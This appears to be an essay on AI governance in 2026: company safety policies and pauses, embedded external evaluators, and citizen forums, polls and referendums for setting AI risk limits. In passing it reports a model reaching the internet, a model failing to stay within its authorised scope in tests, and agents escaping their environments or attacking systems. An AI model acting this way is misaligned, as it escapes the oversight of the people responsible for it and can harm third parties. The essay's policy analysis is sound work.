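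The timing of the change supports the critics, because a rule offers little protection if a company can replace it just as it may start to apply. On 10 February, Anthropic concluded that its latest model had not crossed the old policy's threshold for AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and more subjective than it would like. The new policy took effect two weeks later.

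GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment by a research centre on AI governance, is more sympathetic. It argues that honesty about a company's constraints is better than commitments nobody will keep, and it supports the new public reports, although they still rely largely on the company's own account. It also raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their promises.

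Anthropic now sets itself public goals and grades its own progress. In February it set a goal of building an internal method for finding ways around its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons. The method had to be at least as good as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met this goal in October, almost three months early. Setting the standard beforehand makes the claim more credible, but Anthropic also ran the comparison and announced the result itself.

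In November, Anthropic postponed the pre-training of its next model, which had been planned for that month, until January. Pre-training is the stage in which a model learns from a vast body of data. The company's policy apparently did not require the delay, and Amodei said that no incident had prompted it. Six weeks is a substantial delay when the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. The company was also about to offer shares to the public, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a summary of a *Financial Times* report. So a company can restrain itself without having pledged to, even when it wants to attract investors. But Anthropic could also have chosen not to wait, and outsiders can't easily check what a company's schedule would otherwise have been.

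### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's precautions in 2026 were expensive. The monitoring it introduced in the summer has a computing overhead of about 20%, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). In September it halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. It also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' account of a *Wall Street Journal* report. A company concerned only with the next quarter's results would probably have released the model.

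OpenAI halted its training only after a model had got onto the internet, about two months after the attack on Hugging Face had shown the danger. A company with access to the evidence may also not look at it in time, as OpenAI's late discovery of the Medicare breach showed. And OpenAI itself decided when it was safe to resume training.

A company can change who oversees safety as easily as it can change its rules. In August, OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its work to other groups, according to an AI-generated summary of news coverage in the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). The reorganisation may have been sensible, bringing safety closer to everyday work. But OpenAI was also beginning to rewrite the *Preparedness Framework*, the rules the team had been responsible for.

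InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI says its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it had to decide without knowing whether other laboratories applied similar standards. This is evidence for the critics' claim that companies lose ground to rivals when they show restraint, though OpenAI still paused.

### Evaluators inside the companies

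In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators access similar to its employees', and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic has since begun working with such evaluators. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations for a pilot programme. METR is studying alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire analyses what happens inside models during training, Transluce looks for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Apollo Research examines whether models could secretly work against their developers.

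Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months, far longer than METR had for its Hugging Face inquiry. It will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but can't ask it to remove a finding just for being unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation with an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which sets out these terms, the blogger thezvi welcomes the programme and the choice of evaluators, but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's promise.

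Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that only two of the organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read internal staff messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not pre-approved. OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

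The restrictions on conversations matter most. A worried engineer may know which test gave an embarrassing result, but an evaluator who can read only the documents OpenAI selects might never hear about it. Landemore and Tang's objection that developers choose the standards still applies. Developers placed a similar limit on an earlier exercise, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). They gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, but METR could publish a developer's private information only with that developer's approval.

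OpenAI says the programme also supports its commitments under the White House accord, in which it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. The accord is voluntary, but OpenAI hired four credible evaluators within seven weeks of signing it, which is faster than most legislation. OpenAI was also under pressure from a series of scandals, so it is hard to attribute the hiring to the accord or the company's conscience alone. If the programme gives evaluators less access than Altman promised, nobody can make OpenAI provide the access he promised.

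### Companies that ask for limits

By December 2026, both companies were asking for rules that would limit them. Amodei wants the law to require risk assessments before training, independent tests, embedded evaluators, limits on AI that improves itself, and a controlled pace of development. Under his proposal, regulators could block a model's training, internal use, or release if they found the risk unacceptable. He still thinks stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable.

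Anthropic's lobbying was less clear-cut. Thezvi reports that Nathan Calvin of Encode criticised a draft bill Anthropic had given to Congress, which would have overridden significant parts of state law and made it hard for the federal government to block a model. Amodei answered with a list of costly choices Anthropic had made for safety, such as delaying a model called Mythos and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Calvin and Amodei can both be right, since a company can accept real costs for safety and still prefer a law that leaves it plenty of freedom.

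Hours after Amodei published his proposals, Altman and Brockman suggested limiting how far AI may exceed human abilities. They argue that even a fully aligned system could escape control if people no longer understood it, and that society should decide how far to go. They do not say who would enforce the limit.

OpenAI wants to base the limit mainly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, with lower figures being better. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. Pachocki concedes that different laboratories' figures are hard to compare and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A developer could therefore stay within a perplexity limit while its models became more capable in other ways. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's published figures, because they come from the company's own code. Unless that changed,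 society could set the limit but would have to trust OpenAI's claim to have complied.

### Consulting the public

Companies have also asked ordinary people for advice. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to write and vote on rules for a chatbot. Anthropic trains its models partly on a "constitution", a set of written principles for judging their answers. It used the public's rules to train an experimental model. About half of the ideas in the public's version matched Anthropic's own, but the participants emphasized objectivity and accessibility for people with disabilities more. The experimental model showed less social bias than one trained on the company's version and did about as well on language and mathematics.

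Anthropic credited the exercise for a principle on respect for disability rights that it added to the constitution for Claude 3, its 2024 family of models. The constitution still matters because Anthropic's 2026 safety policy includes checks for training that departs from it. But participants were asked how a chatbot should behave, not whether Anthropic should build a more powerful one.

In 2023, OpenAI announced ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments in deciding democratically how AI should behave, and in early 2024 it set up a team to build on the results. In 2025 it asked more than 1,000 people in various countries to judge chatbot answers, and compared their preferences with its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. The participants mostly agreed with the document, and OpenAI changed it in some places where they didn't. These changes concerned what a chatbot should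 say. On severe risks, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* states only that the company "may" seek advice from outside experts and other stakeholders.

Meta's community forums with Stanford began in 2022 and have grown into a joint effort by several companies that includes the 2025 forum on AI agents. They are the most ambitious of these consultations in size and method. Rose, who worked on the programme at Meta, sees them as a model for other companies, but he writes that many organisations treated early public consultations on AI as "nice to have" and kept them apart from their main decisions.

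The forums' opinion figures can't show whether Meta changed a product because of the forums. To show that the wearables forum made a difference, for example, Meta would have to publish what it had planned for its glasses before the forum and what it did after it. A company that wanted to take consultation seriously could answer each recommendation in writing and explain any refusal. Anthropic already publishes a list of changes to its safety policy, so it could easily add which changes came from the public.

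### Comparing the procedures

In an emergency, a company's speed and access to information matter most. Nobody should wait for a jury before stopping an AI agent that is attacking a hospital. These advantages matter less for deciding how much risk is acceptable, because that decision rarely has to be made within a week and the company has a large financial interest in it. Other procedures involve fewer conflicts of interest but depend on the company for much of their evidence, so the power to make it hand over documents would help considerably.

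| Procedure | Information | Speed | Incentives | Power to compel | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company decision | Direct access to models, logs and staff | Seconds to weeks | Profits from a release but would bear only part of a disaster | Strong over its own staff and systems, none over rivals | To its board and shareholders; to others mainly through lawsuits, regulators and the press |
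| Trial | What the parties obtain and the judge admits | Usually months or years | Parties want to win; jurors should have no stake | Court orders for evidence and witnesses, within limits | Public proceedings and appeals, but juries rarely explain a verdict |
| Legislative hearing | Testimony and any documents members can obtain | Weeks to arrange, often years to produce a law | Members want good policy, but also votes and attention | Subpoenas, which are weak against people abroad | Voters can remove members |
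| Science court | Evidence that each side files and the other challenges | Probably months | The side that is already winning prefers to stay away | None, unless a law provides it | Judges publish their rulings, but nobody elects them |
| Citizen forum | Briefing material and invited witnesses | Days of meetings after months of preparation | Members usually have little at stake personally; organisers and funders may have more | Usually none | Members publish recommendations, but voters can't remove them and officials can ignore them |

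## Which decisions a citizen forum should make

In November 2026 Dario Amodei told CBS's *60 Minutes* that he was deeply uncomfortable with a few companies making decisions about AI. When the interviewer then asked who had elected him and Sam Altman, he answered "No one". Townhall's *Should Voters Get a Say on AI?* (2026) quotes the exchange and argues that putting innovation to a vote would be a mistake, because fear tends to outweigh everything else. The public could have a say without voting on the whole technology, through a citizen forum that advises a government, sets the risk tolerance that a regulator applies, sets the pace of AI development, or vetoes particular models.

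### Four powers

| Power | What members would have to know | Who would enforce the result |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | The options and the main arguments for each | Nobody, though a law could oblige officials to reply |
| Set risk tolerance | Which harms and benefits are at stake, who gets them, and what evidence each possible limit would require | A regulator that can refuse a licence |
| Set the pace of development | How much safety research a delay would allow, what it would cost, and how rivals would respond | Every government with a frontier developer, using inspectors |
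| Veto a model or training run | Test results, the state of the safeguards and some security secrets, often within weeks | A regulator or court that can stop the company at once |

Mistakes by a forum that only advises are less serious, because officials will check its proposals before acting on them, but officials can also ignore the forum. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) offers a framework of "democracy levels" for evaluating attempts to involve the public in decisions about AI, which could help outsiders tell whether a forum has real influence.

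Setting risk tolerance suits a citizen forum better than any other binding decision. *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026), a short essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that assemblies are exceptionally good at judging what a society values and how much risk it will bear. They can take their time over these judgments, and nobody has to diagnose an urgent technical fault first.

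Members would still need some technical help, because a limit is useful only if someone can check it. Suppose a forum decides that an AI agent may break out of its assigned environment in at most 1 in 1,000 long tasks. Statistically, 100 tests without a breakout support a limit of about 3%, so testers would need about 3,000 such tests to support the forum's limit and about 3 million to support a limit of 1 in a million. A very strict limit therefore amounts to a ban if developers must prove they meet it before they get a licence, but it may stop nothing if the regulator has to prove the danger. Members should decide who has the burden of proof when they choose the limit.

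A forum can also choose between options that specialists have prepared. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a council of 100 randomly selected Americans who would serve for two years after a three-month briefing. They would pick three AI constitutions, like the one Anthropic uses to train Claude, from drafts by developers, researchers and members of the public who collect 100,000 signatures. A government testing centre would check the drafts for missing parts and undue risks. Developers could ignore the result, but they would lose federal contracts.

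The government would enforce the council's choice by refusing to buy models that don't follow it, which gives the council some power without a new regulator. However, developers could still sell other customers models trained to different standards. A constitution also governs how a model behaves, not how capable the next one may be, so Frazier's council would leave the most dangerous decisions to the companies.

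The pace of development is harder to decide because it depends on what other countries do. Amodei thinks developers in democratic countries can't slow down by more than America's lead over China, according to Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026). If that lead were six months, an American forum that accepted his argument could choose a delay of at most six months. Members might reject the argument, but they would need to hear from specialists on China as well as AI researchers.

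The pace also need not be the same for all AI. In SayIt's *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (2026), Audrey Tang compares AI tools to means of transport, from bicycles to rockets. Tang would let safe uses such as translation speed up and move computing power to them from systems nobody understands. A forum could sensibly discuss that choice, but the same model may be able to both translate and hack, and then nobody could speed up one ability without the other.

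A citizen forum is poorly suited to vetoing individual models. If five developers each released four models a year and forum members needed four days to hear the evidence on each model, the members would sit for 80 days a year. Splitting the work between several forums would save time, but two forums might treat very similar models differently. Xiyue adds that members usually lack the specialised knowledge to diagnose a technical incident, and that sharing the necessary details with them could be dangerous.

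Actual forums give little support to Townhall's claim that the public would block everything. The Cambridge board let the DNA research go ahead, and people who took part in Meta's forums came away more positive about AI. Townhall also argues that the free market already lets people steer AI through what they buy. That gives customers influence, but a rogue agent could also harm people who have never bought anything from its developer, for example by disabling their hospital's computers.

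### What became of the French proposals

Advice can fail even when a president has promised to follow it. Between October 2019 and June 2020, 150 people chosen by lottery met as the French Citizens' Convention for Climate. The government asked them how France could cut its greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030 in a socially fair way. President Emmanuel Macron had said he would send their proposals "without filter" to a referendum, to parliament or to his ministers.

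The members produced 149 proposals. Macron immediately rejected three: a lower speed limit on motorways, a tax on dividends, and a change to the preamble of the constitution. The government and parliament then weakened many of the others. For example, the convention wanted to end domestic flights on routes where a train takes less than four hours, but the climate law of 2021 set the limit at two and a half hours. A planned referendum on adding the environment to Article 1 of the constitution never took place because the two chambers of parliament couldn't agree on the wording. In February 2021 the members gave the government's response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10.

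The members were judging their own proposals, so the mark they gave is not a neutral measure of success. Parliament also had the right to amend the measures, and some did become law. Macron was wrong to promise something he couldn't deliver. A government that convenes a forum on AI could ask for a few clear answers instead of 149 proposals, and promise only to accept each one or publish its reasons for refusing within a fixed time.

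The convention's members worked out how to reach the 40% target, which the government had already chosen. Xiyue cites the convention as an example of citizens applying values to a collective objective, but it is better evidence that ordinary people can write detailed policy than that they can set a limit on risk.

### The argument that rivals need a witness

Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, and Tang want a forum to help set the pace of frontier AI for the whole world. Landemore had already argued for choosing citizens by lottery to govern AI, with Andrew Sorota and Tang, in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (2023). Their September 2026 essay adds an argument about how rivals come to trust each other:

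1. The race to build powerful AI is a stag hunt and not a prisoner's dilemma.
2. Players in a stag hunt need assurance that the others will cooperate, and don't need a world power to force them.
3. Assurance requires verification and a witness whom every side believes.
4. Evaluators engaged by the companies can't be that witness.
5. A citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity, independent of both the companies and national governments, could be.

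The stag hunt comes from a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays in position. Any hunter can leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, but then the others go hungry. Here the stag is a slowdown long enough to make AI safe, and the hare is the lead that one company or country gains by racing on alone. The table shows one player's payoffs in invented units, where more is better.

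| Your choice | If your rival slows down | If your rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 4 | 0 |
| Race, in a stag hunt | 3 | 2 |
| Race, in a prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 2 |

In the stag hunt, a player who expects the rival to slow down does best by slowing down too, because 4 beats 3. A player who expects the rival to race should race. If *p* is the probability that the rival slows down, then slowing down is better when:

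4*p* > 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*)

This is true when *p* is above two-thirds, so evidence that raises a government's confidence from 50% to 80% would change its best choice. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is the best choice whatever the rival does, so assurance would not change it.

The first premise therefore depends on how much a lead is worth. Suppose it is worth 6 if all goes well and −4 if the race ends in disaster, and leave the other payoffs as they are. A government that puts the chance of disaster at 30% values the lead at 3 and is in a stag hunt. One that puts it at 10% values the lead at 5 and is in a prisoner's dilemma. The dividing line is 20%, so the premise holds only for governments that already take the danger seriously, and experts disagree about how serious it is. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that President Trump said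 in September that "whoever wins AI, wins", which suggests he values the lead above anything a shared slowdown could offer. If one government thinks this way, the other has good reason to race as well.

Verification helps in a stag hunt, but the parties can sometimes verify each other without a separate witness. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy their medium-range missiles, and each sent its own inspectors to the other's sites. AI is harder to inspect than missiles because a developer can make a model more capable by changing its software, which no satellite would detect. That is a reason to improve inspections, whoever carries them out.

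The premise about evaluators is sound, because a rival government has no reason to believe a report by the developer's own contractors. But a citizens' assembly isn't the only alternative. The two governments could appoint the inspectors themselves or create an international agency, as they did for nuclear material.

The last premise is the weakest. Citizens can't read an AI system's logs, so they would have to rely on inspectors, and each government would need to trust both the inspectors and the assembly. If a body of 100 people reflected the world's population, about 17 would come from China and 4 from the United States. The US government might doubt that the Chinese members could speak freely or go home safely after an unwelcome vote. The Chinese government might suspect organisers with Western funding. Organisers would also need its permission to hold a lottery in China, which would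 make the assembly less independent than the argument requires.

In 2021 a Global Assembly of 100 people chosen by lottery discussed the climate and presented its conclusions at the COP26 summit in Glasgow. *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) describes plans for a permanent successor, which would also start with climate. The 2021 assembly showed that such a group can meet and agree, but no government had to change its policy as a result.

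In a pure stag hunt, governments wouldn't have to obey the assembly, because each would slow down out of self-interest once it trusted the others. But someone has to define what counts as slowing down. If the assembly chose a pace that one government disliked, the plan would work only if that government accepted it anyway. The reactions to Amodei's call for a slower pace were not encouraging. According to Eunews, Trump dismissed the warnings as exaggerated, White House adviser David Sacks said the companies were free to slow down on their own, and China's foreign ministry warned against fearmongering and "vicious competition".

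Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* describes a related plan. Companies would first put questions to hundreds of millions of users through their chatbots. People would then discuss the results online in real time, and national assemblies and then a global one would revise them. Landemore acknowledges that the outcome would bind governments only through reputation, as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights does. Governments that refused to take part could lose access to joint safety research, favourable chip supplies and diplomatic credibility.

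Other governments would have to impose those penalties, and the penalties would work better against small countries than against the United States, which itself restricts sales of advanced chips to China. Public pressure is also uneven, because an American president might lose votes over an assembly's verdict, but a Chinese leader doesn't face a competitive election. The assembly could therefore slow one side more than the other, as each side fears.

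An international assembly could more plausibly play a smaller role. If governments first agreed among themselves on inspections and inspectors, the assembly could question the inspectors in public about what they were allowed to see. Its members wouldn't need to understand the software to notice that a country had closed a data centre to inspection. Public questioning would give rival countries one more reason to believe the inspectors' reports.

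### A citizens' track at the United Nations

The Citizens' Track on AI, a coalition of civil society groups whose supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Global Citizens' Assembly, has made a more modest proposal. It wants community assemblies and global citizen deliberation to be central to international AI governance. It launched a white paper around the time of meetings in Geneva in July 2026, then published recommendations for the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a United Nations meeting where governments and other groups discuss AI. In September it held workshops to design a toolkit for local assemblies.

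*OpenGovHub discussion* (2024), by Connected by Data, now the track's interim secretariat, set out several forms this could take. In one, regional panels would meet before a summit or scientific report and send delegates to present their conclusions. In another, a global assembly chosen by lottery would work alongside assemblies that communities organise themselves. Regional panels would be easier to set up, and their delegates could point out where regions disagree, whereas a single global report might obscure those differences for the sake of consensus.

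All of this lets citizens advise, but the Dialogue can't stop a training run. Its member governments disagree about whether anyone should have that power, since the White House opposes a global regulator. The track could still influence what diplomats discuss, particularly if they have to respond to its recommendations before the next meeting.

Some groups want citizen forums to have much more power. Peace Magazine's *Project Save the World's "AI Risk Inquiry" Final Recommendations* (2026), from a group that studied AI risk together for five weeks, recommends a Global Citizens AI Assembly that would prescribe solutions and monitor whether countries obey the law. It suggests that the International Court of Justice could authorise enforcement, but that court can decide a case only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction, and neither the United States nor China accepts it in general.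 The group considered a pause in AI development ideal but "unrealistic" because people were adopting AI so fast, so even a forum with the power to impose a pause might decide against it.

### Objections to giving forums power

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich doubts that AI needs this kind of participation. In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023), he argues that much of AI does not raise the problem of legitimacy that democracy is meant to solve, and that public participation duplicates what existing institutions do. He adds that participation takes time and money, which people don't have equally, and can overlook moral problems that the majority doesn't notice. He would rather democratize the agencies and officials who already govern.

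His first point is convincing for most AI products, since a choice such as how a chatbot formats a shopping list doesn't need a citizen assembly. It is much weaker for a training run that could kill people who never agreed to the risk, because imposing such a risk looks more like an act of government than a private sale. His point about duplication would be stronger if American law already gave an agency the power to stop a dangerous model. The cost is lower when 100 paid members take part instead of everyone. But he is right that a majority can vote for an unfair distribution of risk, so courts would still need to protect people's rights. A forum that sets the limit for a regulator is close to what he recommends, because officials would apply the limit and answer for the result.

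Cristina Lafont, a philosopher at Northwestern University, supports public deliberation but objects to letting a small group decide for everyone else. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), she argues that giving a forum binding power requires all other citizens to defer to it blindly. Those citizens did not choose the members and can't vote them out. They also can't assume that the members still think as they do, because a forum is meant to change people's minds through evidence and discussion.

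A common reply is that a random sample shows what the public would think if everyone had heard the evidence. That is true of the public as a whole, but the sample can't show what a particular person would think. If 70% of members end up supporting a limit, a citizen who opposes it can't tell whether she would have joined the 70% or the 30%. Another reply is that many more people could take part. Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that software that summarises discussions could let tens of thousands join while still talking in small groups. But 50,000 participants in the United States would be one person in about 6,800, and the rest would still have to defer.

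It would be better to limit what a forum can decide alone. Lafont herself values forums that alert other citizens to a problem or challenge a decision, because those citizens can then judge the arguments. A risk limit proposed by a forum could require approval by parliament or a referendum before it takes effect. This takes longer, but it would give people outside the forum a way to reject the limit.

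A forum's slowness matters most in an emergency. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* claims that panels drawn by lot can reconvene quickly enough to keep up with technology. It cites ten European Citizens' Panels with about 2,000 participants, but these are better evidence that people can deliberate across borders than that they can do so in a crisis. As Xiyue suggests, a forum could instead set the limits of emergency action beforehand. For example, it could have decided early in 2026 that a company whose agents break into an outside system must stop the training run involved until a government inspector allows it to resume. Officials could then have applied that rule immediately after the Hugging Face attack, without asking the forum's members to investigate.

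A forum could also meet afterwards to review whether everyone behaved properly. Xiyue thinks this suits assemblies well, although members would depend on investigators for the facts. To judge how OpenAI handled the Medicare breach, members would have to know when its staff found out and what the staff understood at the time.

National borders limit every power a forum might have except giving advice. A country can impose the limit its forum sets on developers within its territory and on foreign companies that want to sell there. A large market like the European Union has more influence than a small one, because few developers would want to lose its customers. But denying market access wouldn't stop a model that escapes in another country from entering.

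A forum's funders can also influence it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* notes that ideas about lotteries and deliberation have inspired AI developers to fund research on democracy. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (2026) argues that only a founder independent of the industry can write rules that bind the powerful, and rules out universities that the industry increasingly funds. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* objects that companies decide whether to use what people tell them, and calls such consultations "dressed up 'market research'".

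Landemore's plan for a global consultation is open to this criticism because it would start on the companies' own platforms. She once advised an OpenAI programme on public participation, and she admits that the models which would summarise people's answers are not neutral. She cites a comparison by *The Economist* of 25 models with surveys in 88 countries, in which the models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average respondent's. She would still use the platforms because, she says, nobody else can reach so many people so quickly. But relying on the companies makes the first draft less independent than the witness she and Tang later called for.

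Governments could collect a compulsory levy from developers and give the money to a body that developers don't control, so they couldn't withdraw funding after an unwelcome result. The levy wouldn't protect a forum from the government, so several parties in parliament should have to approve the organisers. Choosing members by lottery protects a forum less than *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* implies. Nobody can bribe members before the draw, but lobbyists would soon learn the names of those who serve for two years.

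### What "strong public buy-in" could mean

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were among the signatories. The ban would last until there is "broad scientific consensus" that superintelligence will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". The statement doesn't say how anyone would measure either condition, or which country's public would have to agree.

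A poll would be the quickest way to measure public opinion. Hendrix compares five national polls from 2026 in which between 55% and 77% of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down, depending partly on the wording. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites another in which 63% favoured pausing AI development and data centre construction to put safeguards in place. Someone who only objects to a data centre near her home might support such a pause without having any opinion about superintelligence.

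These figures suggest there is no strong public buy-in today. They can't show whether people would support superintelligence after scientists agreed it was safe, because the polls asked about a different situation. Most respondents also answer without hearing the arguments. *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* (Frazier, 2026) says polls give only broad indicators of how people may judge different proposals.

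A forum would measure informed opinion. Members could discuss a specific plan, including who would build the system, who could switch it off and how people would share the benefits. If 65 out of 100 members supported the plan, the margin of error would be about 9 points either way, so support among an equally well-informed public could be anywhere from about 56% to 74%. More importantly, the members can't consent to the plan on behalf of millions of other people.

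A referendum lets everyone take part and gives a clear result. Ireland has combined referendums with citizens' assemblies. One assembly recommended changing the constitutional ban on abortion, and 66% of voters agreed to remove it in 2018. But in 2024 voters rejected by large majorities two amendments on the family and care that were based on another assembly's recommendations. The government had changed the assembly's wording, so the defeat doesn't prove that voters disagreed with the members, but it shows that support in a forum can't replace a public vote.

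A forum could help write the referendum question and a summary of the evidence, and voters could then decide whether to lift the ban on superintelligence. "Strong" support might mean 60% in favour and a minimum turnout, as long as the organisers fix both figures before the campaign. Later polls could show whether support lasted, and a large fall could trigger another vote. Countries would have to agree on what happens if Americans vote yes and Indians vote no, since both would face the consequences if the scientists were wrong.
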